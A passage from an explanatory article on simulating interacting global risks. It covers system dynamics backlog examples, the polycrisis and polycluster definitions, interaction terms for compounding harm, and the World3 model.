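# Simulating interdependent global risks, and the polycluster idea of compounding risks

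## Interacting risks and the kinds of model used to study them

A global risk is the possibility of an event or trend that would do serious harm in many countries at once. The usual examples are war, pandemics, climate change, financial collapse and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks affect one another. A war can cut off the grain that other countries import, and a debt crisis can leave a government without money for hospitals when an epidemic arrives. Researchers have tried to simulate such interactions since the early 1970s, when a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3, a computer model of the whole world. Some models use physical measurements or trade records, and others use the scored opinions of experts. Many researchers look for sets of related risks whose combined impact exceeds the sum of the separate impacts. Such a set is called a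 *polycluster*, though the term is rare.

Most research still examines each global risk separately. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge observes that specialists typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war in isolation, although all four threaten the same highly connected society.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an online reference from the United Nations, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing and other assets in places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability covers the characteristics, such as poverty or weak masonry, that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. An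 earthquake in an empty desert carries no disaster risk because no people or assets are exposed to it.

The division helps writers avoid the common mistake of calling a hazard a risk. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, advised contributors to Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports against writing "flood risk" when they mean only that floods will become more frequent or more intense. The risk depends on that hazard, how many people live on the flood plain and how well they can cope, and all three change over time. The vocabulary varies between fields. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, define risk by the probability of a damaging event, the potential loss, and the vulnerability of the system it strikes.

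One event can affect another through any of these parts. A war may damage the water supply, making an epidemic more likely (hazard); crowd refugees into camps where infection spreads (exposure); and destroy the clinics that would have treated them (vulnerability). An analyst who estimates epidemic risk from peacetime records will miss all three effects.

Assessing risks one at a time also hides shared causes. Suppose the harvests in two countries each fail one year in ten. If the failures are independent, both harvests fail in the same year about once a century. If a single ocean pattern drives both, they could fail together as often as once a decade. An analyst who studied each country separately could get both failure rates right and still underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of ten.

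Risks can also have knock-on effects. In the summer of 2010, a heatwave over western Russia damaged crops and fed wildfires, whose smoke reached Moscow during the hot weather. The government banned grain exports, which spread the effects to importing countries. Reisinger and colleagues count responses to climate change as a source of risk in their own right, since a measure may fail or do harm elsewhere. A figure in the IPCC's sixth assessment distinguishes cascades, in which one event triggers another, from cases in which independent causes coincide. Breaking a causal link helps only against cascades, though both can produce a very bad year.

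Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads until the whole system stops working. Definitions differ in emphasis, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) collects several. Helbing's definition requires the failures to be interdependent, in a network of connected components, and not merely numerous. Connection has benefits too. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) repeat a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

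Where a shock comes from affects the choice of model. *Resilience* (2026) uses earthquakes as an example of exogenous risk, which originates outside the system. An insurer can use past records to estimate how often earthquakes above a given magnitude strike a region, and the state of the buildings to estimate what fraction of a town would collapse, without the collapse changing the odds of the next earthquake. A bank panic is an endogenous risk because each failure frightens depositors elsewhere and makes further failures more likely, so a model of it has to represent the inside of the system.

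The line between endogenous and exogenous factors depends partly on where the modeller chooses to set the model's boundary. In the lecture *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002), director of MIT's System Dynamics Group, argues that almost nothing is truly exogenous. Even weekend rain on the American east coast may be partly caused by exhaust fumes emitted during the working week.

### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

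System dynamics, the method behind World3, represents a system as stocks, the flows that change them, and feedback loops with delays. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bathtub. The flows are the rates at which water enters and drains.

In a hypothetical state, 10 new problems arise every month, such as a flooded district, a failing bank or an outbreak of disease. The state can deal with 12 a month. Any it cannot deal with go into a backlog, which is the stock. Each month's backlog equals the previous month's backlog plus arrivals minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. Shock A raises arrivals to 12 a month, and shock B cuts capacity to 10.

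| Case | Arrivals per month | Capacity per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Shock A alone | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Shock B alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both shocks | 12 | 10 | 24 |

Tested separately, neither shock does any harm, because the state normally has spare capacity of 2 a month and each shock uses up exactly that much. Together they require 4 a month, so a backlog grows by 2 a month and reaches 24 after a year. The combined backlog exceeds the sum of the separate ones only because of the spare capacity. If the state had begun with 12 arrivals a month and a capacity of 12, each shock alone would have left a backlog of 24 and the two together 48, which is the sum.

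So far nothing in the example reacts to the backlog. Feedback means that a chain of causes returns to its starting point. A balancing loop counteracts a change, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009), a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, illustrates balancing loops with a heated room. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the room cools, while heat leaks out through the walls. If the night becomes too cold or the furnace too weak, the temperature drops whatever the thermostat setting. Meadows writes that every balancing loop has such a breakdown point. In the backlog example, shock A corresponds to the colder night and shock B to the weaker furnace.

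A reinforcing loop makes the backlog grow faster. Suppose that neglected problems cause new ones, at a rate of one a month for every 10 in the backlog. With both shocks in force, the backlog after a year is then about 43 instead of 24. More importantly, the loop can keep the backlog growing after the shocks end. The state then regains its spare capacity of 2 a month, which can only offset the new problems from a backlog of 20. If both shocks end after seven months, the backlog is 19 and begins to shrink very slowly. If they end after eight months, it is 23 and keeps growing, even though arrivals from outside and capacity have both returned to normal.

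Delay matters for a similar reason. If we again leave out the breeding and keep both shocks in force, the state might start training extra staff as soon as the backlog appears. If training takes six months, 12 problems will be waiting by the time it ends. New staff who can handle 2 a month will stop the growth, but the backlog will stay at 12. To clear it within another year, they must handle 3 a month. Meadows makes the same point about debt: repayments must cover the interest that accrues while the debtor is paying. People can use information about a stock only to change what happens later, and the stock will have changed by then.

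This takes only arithmetic, yet people are bad at it. Sterman reports an experiment in which graduate students at MIT saw a graph of water flowing in and out of a bathtub and had to sketch the quantity in the tub. Only 36% got it right. In an easier version, 172 students at MIT's business school looked at a graph of people entering and leaving a shop. Nearly all of them (94%) could tell when the most people entered or left, so they could read the graph. But only 42% could tell when the shop was fullest, which is the moment when departures overtake arrivals. If trained people misjudge a single stock with no feedback, their unaided guesses about a dozen connected ones deserve little trust. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down and let a computer work out the consequences, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are right.

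The size of a backlog or other loss is only part of the damage. Kovalenko and Sornette describe the response to a shock by how far a system falls, how long the fall takes, what level it recovers to, and how long the recovery takes. A second shock during the recovery hits a system already below its normal level, so the order and spacing of events can matter as much as their number.

### Other families of model

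A network contagion model treats risks, banks or countries as nodes, and the influences between them as links. Its inputs are the chance that each node fails on its own, the chance that a failed node brings down a neighbour and, in many versions, the chance of recovery. The simulation runs in steps, using random numbers to decide which nodes fail. Many runs together show how often each node fails, how large the cascades become and which starting points lead to the worst of them. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) builds a model of this kind on a World Economic Forum survey in which experts rated the likelihood of global risks and their influence on one another, which means that much of the input is opinion.

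An agent-based model simulates individual actors, such as people, households, firms or governments. The modeller specifies a starting population, rules of behaviour, and who meets or trades with whom. The output is the overall pattern that results from the agents' behaviour, usually given as a spread of results over many runs. An agent-based version of the backlog might contain twelve officials who each solve one problem a month and become more likely to resign as their files pile up. A collapse in capacity would then result from the officials' behaviour, without the modeller adding a "shock B". Agent-based models suit situations in which people differ and react to each other. However, they need a large number of behavioural rules, many of which the modeller has to guess, and quite different rules can produce the same overall pattern.

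To build a cross-impact model, the modeller lists several systems, gives each a few possible future states, and asks experts to score how strongly each state of one system favours or hinders each state of the others. The scores are used to find consistent scenarios, which are combinations of states that support one another. For example, if trade can be open or closed and relations between countries can be friendly or hostile, the only consistent scenarios might be open trade with friendly relations and closed trade with hostile ones. The *Polycrisis Core Model*, from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, applies the method to the world in 2040. Each consistent scenario is a pattern the world could settle into. The method does not represent time, and does not by itself show how likely a pattern is or how the world would reach it.

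A quantified scenario attaches numbers to a story about the future. It takes assumed paths for the main driving factors and calculates the paths of the quantities that depend on them. Meadows does this with world population. At the 2007 rates of 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the population would more than double within 60 years. If a disease raised deaths to 30 per 1,000, the population would gradually shrink, and if births fell to match deaths by 2035, it would level off. The calculation is the same each time, so the results differ only because of the assumptions about births and deaths.

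### Calibration, validation and the standing of a result

Calibration means setting a model's numbers so that its output fits known data. Validation means testing the model on data that weren't used to set those numbers. For the backlog, a modeller might fit arrivals and capacity to ten years of government records, then check whether the model reproduces the next five years. A good fit to the first ten years proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data.

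A model may pass validation without being tested on the situation that matters. Suppose the fifteen years of records include normal times, several cases of shock A and several of shock B, but never both at once, and the backlog was zero throughout. Models in which neglected problems create new ones quickly, slowly or not at all will then match the records equally well, because no problems were neglected. Their results differ only when the two shocks coincide. Anyone who models rare combinations of global risks faces this difficulty, and more records from ordinary years do not solve it. Social systems add a further obstacle because, as Kovalenko and Sornette point out, researchers understand their feedback loops and couplings (how strongly the state of one system changes another) much less well than those of natural systems.

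Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs change. If it takes 20 neglected problems, rather than 10, to produce one new problem a month, the backlog after a year of both shocks is about 32 instead of 43. If it takes only 5, the backlog is about 79. The result is even more sensitive to the size of the shocks. If shock A raises arrivals only to 11 and shock B cuts capacity only to 11, the two together leave no backlog. An error of one problem a month in each estimate is therefore enough to change whether the model shows a crisis. A modeller who reports only the figure of 24 leaves out the model's most useful result, which is how close the state is to its limit.

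Model results also differ in how strong a claim they support, from forecasts to projections to exploratory runs. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A projection is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold. For example, "If both shocks last a year, the backlog will reach 24" remains correct even if the shocks never come. In exploratory runs, the modeller varies the assumptions widely to see which outcomes are possible and what separates the good ones from the bad, without claiming that any single run is likely. Exploration is useful under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to value the outcomes.

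Meadows places most system dynamics studies on the exploratory side, and proposes three questions for judging any model: whether the driving factors are likely to behave as assumed, whether the system would react as modelled if they did, and what drives the driving factors. Nobody can settle the first question before the event, so a forecast always rests partly on a guess. The second can be tested against evidence, and the validity of a projection depends on the answer. The third tests the boundary of the model. In the backlog example, the model does not explain what causes shocks A and B. If a war causes both, with refugees increasing arrivals and conscription taking staff from the offices, then treating the shocks as independent understates how often they will occur together.

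## The polycluster idea: when combined harm exceeds the sum of its parts

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* popularized the word *polycrisis*. The report, quoted in Torkington's *We're on the brink of a 'polycrisis'* (2023), describes a polycrisis as "a cluster of related global risks with compounding effects", whose overall impact is greater than the sum of its parts. One such cluster combines the rising cost of living, the failure to limit climate change and growing pressure on natural resources. Some of the links are counterintuitive. Renewable energy cuts emissions, but building it takes large quantities of rare minerals and metals, and a shortage of resources could lead to trade wars or armed conflict.

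The Forum's definition is about risks, although the word "crisis" suggests something already under way. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, criticise many annual risk reports for confusing problems that could happen with problems that are happening. The difference matters to modellers because a combination of risks that has never occurred, unlike a crisis, has left no record of damage. *Polycluster* is a convenient name for the set of risks before they occur, leaving *polycrisis* for crises under way. Its origin is unknown, and seven searches for it, on the web, in a preprint archive and in Wikipedia, found no published source that uses it in this sense. Research on the idea is therefore found in the literature on polycrisis.

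### How the word spread

The idea predates the terms "polycrisis" and "polycluster". In *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) trace its modern form to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's future. In "The Predicament of Mankind" (1970), the group listed 49 problems facing humanity. That work prompted the first computer models of how such problems interact.

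*What Is a Global Polycrisis?* (Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022) describes the early history of the term "polycrisis". The French philosopher and sociologist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern introduced it in their book *Homeland Earth* (1999). Morin and Kern argued that the most vital problem of the day was the way problems, antagonisms and crises were bound together, rather than any single threat. They wrote of "the" polycrisis, meaning one condition that already existed. In 2013 the South African sociologist Mark Swilling used the word for a nested set of crises that "defy reduction to a single cause". He was also more explicit than Morin and Kern that interactions multiply the total impact.

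European politicians and scholars then used it more loosely. Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission, said in 2018 that the European Union had "turned the page from this so-called polycrisis", by which he meant several years of many different troubles. Scholars of the EU applied the word to the debts of southern member states, the arrival of refugees from Syria, Brexit and the rise of the far right. In this usage a polycrisis could be regional and temporary, and the crises only had to coincide.

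Zurich's *The good news hidden inside today’s ‘polycrisis’* (2023), an article from an insurer that helped to produce the Forum's report, credits the historian Adam Tooze with bringing the word back into fashion in the *Financial Times* in October 2022, three months before the Davos meeting. Torkington reports that Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum, spoke at the report's launch of "multiple crises that are happening at the same time, so essentially, a polycrisis". Unrelated crises would fit that description, but the report's own definition also requires that the risks make one another worse.

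### The Cascade Institute's two definitions

The Cascade Institute has done the most to turn "polycrisis" into a research term, and it has revised its definition. Writing for the Institute in April 2022, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon defined a global polycrisis as any combination of three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems and so degrade humanity's prospects catastrophically and irreversibly. They borrowed this threshold of harm from the study of global catastrophic risk, where writers often set it at the death of 10% of humanity. A polycrisis that is not global could stay within one region and do less damage.

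Janzwood and Homer-Dixon set the minimum at three risks because, they argue, analysts can handle two interacting risks without a new concept, but the number of possible combinations explodes with three or more. The number does grow quickly. Two risks form one pair, while ten form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and there are 1,013 ways to choose two or more of them. But risks don't start behaving differently once there are three, and their own illustration starts with two. A drought leads to food shortages and unrest, while rivalry between great powers leads to interference in foreign elections. Together these help authoritarian governments into office, and the resulting instability worsens the food shortage. Pandemics come in only at the end, when the weakened countries cooperate less against the next one.

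On its programme page, *Polycrisis*, the Cascade Institute later defined a global polycrisis as occurring when crises in several global systems "become causally entangled in ways that cause major human harm". This definition drops the earlier version's minimum number, its requirement of catastrophe, and its reference to what the risks could do. The earlier definition describes a polycluster in the sense used here, and the later one describes a polycrisis.

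| | World Economic Forum, 2023 | Cascade Institute, 2022 | Cascade Institute, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What combines | Related global risks | Interacting systemic risks | Crises in global systems |
| How many | Not stated | Three or more | More than one |
| How much harm | Not stated | Catastrophic and irreversible | Major |
| Must the harm exceed the sum? | Yes | Yes | Usually does, but need not |

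As the last row shows, the Institute's researchers now describe the joint harms as different from the sum of the separate ones and usually greater. That wording allows for a polycrisis with no excess harm. Other writers have ruled out that possibility again. For example, *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, cites the Institute's work for a definition in which the combined harm exceeds the sum of its parts.

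Researchers nevertheless agree fairly widely on the general idea. Rakowski and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 2,299 publications, also searched books, and analysed 59 works in detail. They found a common understanding of the polycrisis as several crises that coincide, are causally entangled, and have synergistic and cascading effects. The selection probably accounts for some of this agreement, since the reviewers left out publications that used the term only as a buzzword. They also left out publications about risks, so their finding applies to polycrises and only by extension to polyclusters. The review also concludes that researchers often list the crises but have done little to explore how they interact.

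### Stresses, triggers and crises

Claiming that crises are causally entangled requires some account of their causes. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) sets out the Institute's vocabulary for governments, firms and communities. A *stress* is a slow process that weakens a system over years, such as rising debt or a warming climate. A *trigger* is a fast event, often local and hard to predict, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising. A *crisis* occurs when a trigger pushes a weakened system out of its normal range, suddenly harming many people.

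The Institute pictures the system as a ball in a basin. After a small disturbance, the ball rolls back. Stresses make the basin shallower, so that a push that was once harmless sends the ball over the rim. The crisis lasts while the ball is rolling and ends when it returns to its old basin or settles in a new one, which may be worse. Slavery and imperialism, the Institute's researchers point out, caused immense suffering for centuries as stable arrangements, so they were not crises under this definition.

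The financial crisis of 2008–09 fits the scheme well. Banks had traded more and more securities that depended on overpriced housing, and they held so many of one another's assets that a loss at one weakened the rest. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing commercial banks, cutting interest rates and supplying vast amounts of money, and the world economy then settled into a decade of low growth and very low rates. The scheme is much harder to apply before a crisis. Many systems are under stress at any time, most potential triggers don't cause a crisis, and the Institute's diagrams give no units for the depth of a basin. The diagrams put a multiplication sign between stress and trigger, which conveys that a crisis needs both, but nobody has supplied values for them.

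To connect several systems, the Institute's researchers adapted a three-pathway classification from ecologists who had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems.

*Common stresses* weaken several systems at once. An ageing population needs more health care and strains the economy by shrinking the workforce and raising public spending. A single trigger can also set off crises in several systems, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed did in energy and food.

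*Domino effects* spread from one system to the next. The COVID-19 pandemic deepened inequality, and governments' spending in response helped set off inflation.

*Feedbacks between systems* run in both directions. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which then makes the pandemic worse. In a slower loop, economic turmoil brings to power nationalist leaders who cut their countries' ties with the world economy, which deepens the turmoil. The leaders can blame foreigners for the result, which may help them stay in power.

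The pathways can also explain why crises in different systems occur together. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon compare this to metronomes on a light platform that is free to slide. They start out of step, but each one moves the platform a little, and soon they all tick in unison. The comparison shows how a weak physical link can align separate objects, but it is limited because wars and epidemics lack a metronome's regular beat. The Institute's later work uses "synchronisation" more loosely, to include events in quick succession.

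### What it means to exceed the sum

"The whole exceeds the sum of its parts" sounds like a claim that one could check, and for two events it is. Write L(A) for the loss if only event A occurs, L(B) for the loss if only B occurs, and L(A and B) for the loss if both do. The *interaction term* is

I = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B).

If I is positive, the events cause more damage together than the sum of the damage each would cause alone. If I is zero, the losses add up. I can also be negative, for example when an earthquake destroys a bridge that a later flood would otherwise have destroyed.

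Events are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance, but correlation doesn't measure how much damage they do when they coincide. For example, suppose two risks each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given year and each do 100 units of damage. If they are independent, both occur in 1% of years (10% of 10%). A shared cause could raise this to 3% while each risk still occurs in 10% of years.

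| | Both occur in 1% of years | Both occur in 3% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that exactly one occurs | 18% | 14% |
| Chance that neither occurs | 81% | 83% |
| Expected loss if both together cost 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss if both together cost 300 | 21 | 23 |

The expected loss is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the two events together cost 200, the interaction term is zero, and the expected loss stays at 20 however strongly the risks are correlated. Correlation makes the bad years worse and leaves more years without any loss. An organisation that cares only about its long-run average could ignore this, but an insurer with reserves of 150 could not, because its chance of ruin has tripled.

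If both together cost 300, the interaction term is 100. It now adds to the expected loss in proportion to how often the events coincide: 1% of 100 in the first case and 3% of 100 in the second. In general,

expected loss = P(A) × L(A) + P(B) × L(B) + P(A and B) × I,

where P stands for probability. Correlation works on the average only through the last term, and only if I is not zero. This is why it is so important to know whether global risks have excess damage as well as shared causes. The two make each other matter more.

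A domino effect differs because it makes one of the events more frequent overall. Suppose that B has a 10% chance in years without A and a 30% chance in years with A. Both events still occur in 3% of years, but B now occurs in 12% of years instead of 10%. The expected loss is 22 even if the damage simply adds up. Whether this exceeds the sum of the parts depends on how the analyst estimated B's frequency. An estimate based on years without A would give a total of 20, so the analyst would find an excess of 2. If the analyst used complete records, the estimate would already include the cases of B triggered by A, and there would be no excess.

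The three pathways do not all produce the same kind of compounding. A common stress may only make crises coincide, a domino effect makes some of them more frequent, and a feedback is the most direct way to make each of two crises more damaging while both are under way. The pathways often occur together, but a study that establishes one does not establish the others. Showing that several crises are getting worse at once does not establish excess harm either. For example, a polycrisis could be defined as a vector of figures, one for the severity of each crisis, that are all growing. This definition does not test for excess harm, because the figures could all grow for unrelated reasons. Even if they had a common cause, the vector would not include an estimate of how much harm each crisis would have done without the others.

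With three events, checking pairs is no longer enough. A state might have the spare capacity to handle 5 extra problems a month and face three possible shocks that would each add 2 a month. Any one or two of the shocks would leave no backlog, because they would add at most 4. All three would add 6, so the backlog would grow by 1 a month, reaching 12 after a year. Every pair has an interaction term of zero, so an analyst who checked all the pairs would conclude that the shocks were harmless in combination. This possibility is a better reason for the Institute's original interest in three or more risks than the number of combinations alone. Models whose only inputs are judgements about pairs could miss this kind of harm.

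### The choice of unit and baseline

Two careful analysts who know exactly what happened can still disagree about whether the combined harm exceeded the sum of its parts, because they may measure harm differently. Suppose everyone in a country earns 100 a month and goes hungry below 30, and each of two shocks would halve incomes. One shock leaves people with 50, and both together leave them with 25. Measured by income, the combined loss is 75, which is less than the 100 we get by adding the loss from each shock alone. Measured by hunger, the combined harm exceeds the sum, because everyone goes hungry after both shocks but no one does after only one.

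Whether the combined harm from two shocks exceeds the sum of its parts depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose each shock halves a food supply worth 100. In money, each shock alone costs 50 and the two together cost 75, which is less than the sum. In proportions, each shock is one halving and both are two halvings, which is exactly the sum. If harm is measured by the number of hungry people, it can exceed the sum, because there may be enough food for everybody after one shock but too little for anybody after both. None of these units is wrong, though for most purposes the number of hungry people seems closest to what matters. A modeller who reports that risks compound should name the unit in the same sentence, and readers should be suspicious of an index that blends several units.

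The baseline is similarly difficult to define. Finding the interaction term requires knowing how much harm each event would have done "alone", which can mean two things. It can mean the harm the event would do in today's world in a year when nothing else goes wrong. The Institute's researchers sometimes mean instead the harm each crisis would have done if the systems involved were less tightly connected.

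Suppose that in today's world two events would each cause 100 units of harm alone and 180 together. The combined harm is 20 less than the sum of the separate harms. In a less connected world, each event might cause only 60 units alone, because the damage would not spread as far. Against that baseline, the same 180 is 60 more than the sum. An analyst who switches between these baselines can therefore choose whether the harm appears to compound.

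The less connected world would also be poorer in some respects. *Hosting is not capturing* argues that the links that bring national economies the gains from integration also turn a war into an energy shock or a pandemic into a supply shock, and that the harm from a shock depends on how tightly the affected system is coupled to others. If so, the second baseline mostly measures the harm that comes with connection, which would have to be weighed against the gains before recommending that anyone cut the links. For a government deciding how much grain to store or how many hospital beds to keep free, the first baseline is usually more useful, since the government has to act in the world as it is. This baseline also includes spare capacity. The three shocks of 2 problems a month compounded only because the state could absorb the first 5 problems.

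Historical data rarely include the observations needed for either baseline. An ideal comparison would need years with neither event, years with only A, years with only B, and years with both. The invasion of Ukraine happened while the world was still recovering from the pandemic, so there is no record of the same invasion without a pandemic. Researchers have to construct the missing cases by comparing countries or by running a simulation in which they can switch each shock on and off.

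### From compounding risks to global catastrophe

A polycluster could far exceed the sum of its parts and still fall well short of a global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the image of the tied ladders, observe that research on systemic risk and polycrisis typically deals with smaller disasters than research on global catastrophic risk, and they try to connect the two fields. Their framework uses hazard and vulnerability much as disaster researchers do. Asteroids come from outside human society, but many of the most worrying hazards, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, arise within it. The framework adds *amplification*, the process by which a hazard's effects grow far beyond its direct impact, and *latent risk*, which lies dormant until the world enters a particular state, such as the aftermath of another catastrophe.

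Amplification comes closest to the polycluster idea, but it is broader. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade, a disproportionate loss from one small event that didn't require a second risk to coincide with it. Arnscheidt and colleagues also include in amplification cases where several hazards do more damage together than they would separately, and only these cases have a positive interaction term. A nuclear war that cools the climate and causes famine could belong to either group, depending on whether one treats the famine as a second event or as part of the war's damage.

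Their treatment of latent risk adds order, which the two-event formula leaves out. Imagine a region that has forgotten how to farm without machinery. This does no harm while fuel is available. If a war stops the fuel, the lost knowledge becomes deadly, yet a peacetime study of the region would have recorded no loss from it. An analyst could still write the result as an interaction between the war and the lack of knowledge, but would first have to think of including the lack of knowledge, which doesn't look like a risk.

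Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that vulnerability has grown because the world is more connected, has become less diverse in ways that limit its responses, and relies more on advanced technology. For example, they cite the rise in yearly air passengers from 2 to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019, which gives infections more ways to spread. More connections plausibly increase vulnerability, but they also carry vaccines and food, and the framework doesn't estimate the net effect. Arnscheidt and colleagues say the framework is not a complete causal model. It is most useful as a checklist for people who have equated the risk of a catastrophe with the chance of a hazard and have not asked how the rest of the world would respond.

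The threshold for a global catastrophe is also a choice of unit, so it affects whether harms appear to compound. Suppose two disasters would each kill 6% of humanity, and both together would kill 12%. The deaths add up exactly, so the interaction term is zero, but only the pair passes the 10% threshold. Someone counting deaths would see no compounding, while someone counting global catastrophes would see one arise from two events that were not catastrophes by this definition. The second count may be the right one for a person concerned with the survival of civilisation if something irreversible happens near the threshold, but the 10% figure is a convention and is not evidence of that.

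### Objections to the concept

Many people regard "polycrisis" as a buzzword, and researchers who use the term partly agree. Lawrence, in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, complains that loose and haphazard uses impede the growth of knowledge, and he presents the distinction between stresses and triggers as part of the remedy. Better definitions answer only half of the objection, because even a clearly defined term is uninformative if nobody uses it to rule anything out. The test would be a case in which several crises coincided and researchers looked for excess harm or causal links but reported that there were none. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether researchers have discovered a polycrisis or are just used to describing events that way, since people easily invent stories that connect any two events and a list of ten risks contains 45 pairs.

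The columnist Andreas Kluth objected in 2023 that the world had seen intersecting crises before and did not need a new word for them. The Institute's researchers agree that such crises have happened before. They count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09, which coincided with rising food prices and political unrest, as earlier polycrises. But they consider the degree of connection new, along with the pressure that human activity now puts on the climate and ecosystems. They note that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and that the value of world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. The trade figure is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation. A larger weakness is that trade volume doesn't measure coupling. Two countries that trade heavily but can each find other suppliers may be less exposed to one another than two that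 exchange a single vital product. The researchers' evidence makes it likely that shocks travel further than they did in 1980, but it doesn't show that the combined harm now exceeds the sum of the separate harms by a larger margin.

Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, described arguments about polycrisis as neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outgrow the food supply. He meant that they put too much weight on population growth and scarce resources. The Institute's researchers reply that this misrepresents them, and they are right about the content of their framework. Their list of stresses includes scarce resources, but also inequality, excessive debt and declining trust in institutions, and the three pathways would work even if the world's population were shrinking. Drezner's objection has more force against particular forecasts than against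 the concept. A model that lets scarcity grow but leaves out substitution, new technology and changes in behaviour will tend to produce collapse.

Some critics also object that talk of many entangled crises hides a single cause. One version of this view holds that the interests of capital cause the world's troubles, and that the Davos elite can use the term "polycrisis" to discuss the symptoms without naming the cause. Swilling's definition excludes a single cause by its wording, but this doesn't show that there isn't one. The three pathways can accommodate a single cause more easily, as a common stress that affects every system. A common origin also would not make the links between crises unimportant. Even if one economic system had produced both a debt crisis and a weak health service, the debt crisis could still take money from hospitals during an epidemic.

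The disagreement affects where to intervene. If a single cause drives every crisis and the crises do not affect one another, firebreaks between systems will achieve nothing and only removing the cause will help. If the crises mostly set one another off, removing the original cause may come too late, and the firebreaks are worth building. We cannot tell these cases apart by how often the crises coincide, because a shared cause and a domino effect both produced a joint probability of 3% in the two-risk example. We need evidence about the mechanism to determine whether stopping one crisis would make the next one less likely or less harmful.

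## World3: a system dynamics model of the whole world

World3 traces population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution for the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100. A team at MIT built it for the Club of Rome, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers. It concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. The book sold millions of copies in 30 languages. Nordhaus (1992), an economist and one of its main critics, attributes its reception partly to worries about population and pollution and, after 1973, to rising oil prices and slowing growth.

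The team started from a smaller model, World2, which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had described in his book *World Dynamics* (1971). Critics often attacked the two models together, although some objections apply only to World2.

### How the model is built

The five quantities are stocks, linked by about a hundred causal relationships. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories. Deaths and equipment wearing out counteract this growth.

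The loops affect each other. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser, and more food per person lowers the death rate. Industry also pays for schools and hospitals, which lower deaths and births. But industry uses up resources and emits pollution, which shortens lives and damages harvests. When food per person falls below what people want, capital moves from industry into farming. This balancing loop protects the food supply but slows industrial growth.

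The evidence for these relationships varies. Meadows and colleagues assumed that resource use per person rises steeply with income and then levels off, and records of steel and copper consumption support that shape. They had hardly any data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they tried several curves and found that the model's general behaviour stayed the same. The curve they chose assumes that pollution does almost no harm at ten times its 1970 level and great harm at a hundred times. They argued that leaving the link out would have been a worse guess, because it would have meant assuming that pollution had no effect at all.

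Many of the effects take years to appear. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below two children per couple, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Some carcinogens cause symptoms only after 20 years. In a separate simulation, the team assumed that world use of the pesticide DDT would fall from 1970 and reach zero in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish still rose for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

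A delay does more damage when growth is fast. Suppose the harm from a pollutant appears after 20 years. If pollution grows by 1% a year, its level will then be 22% higher than the level that caused the harm. At 4% a year, it will be 119% higher. *Overshoot* means growing past a limit before the consequences can stop the growth.

### From growth to decline in the standard run

For the *standard run*, Meadows and colleagues assumed no major change in people's values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, as it did in reality. About 95% of the resources available in 1900 remain in 1970, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

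That rate does not stay the same. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts only about 61 years. Half of it is gone after 46 years, and the next quarter is gone nine years later. The world therefore has little time between the first signs of scarcity and severe scarcity.

As the best deposits run out, mining takes more capital. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, reports that extraction in the model takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources remain.

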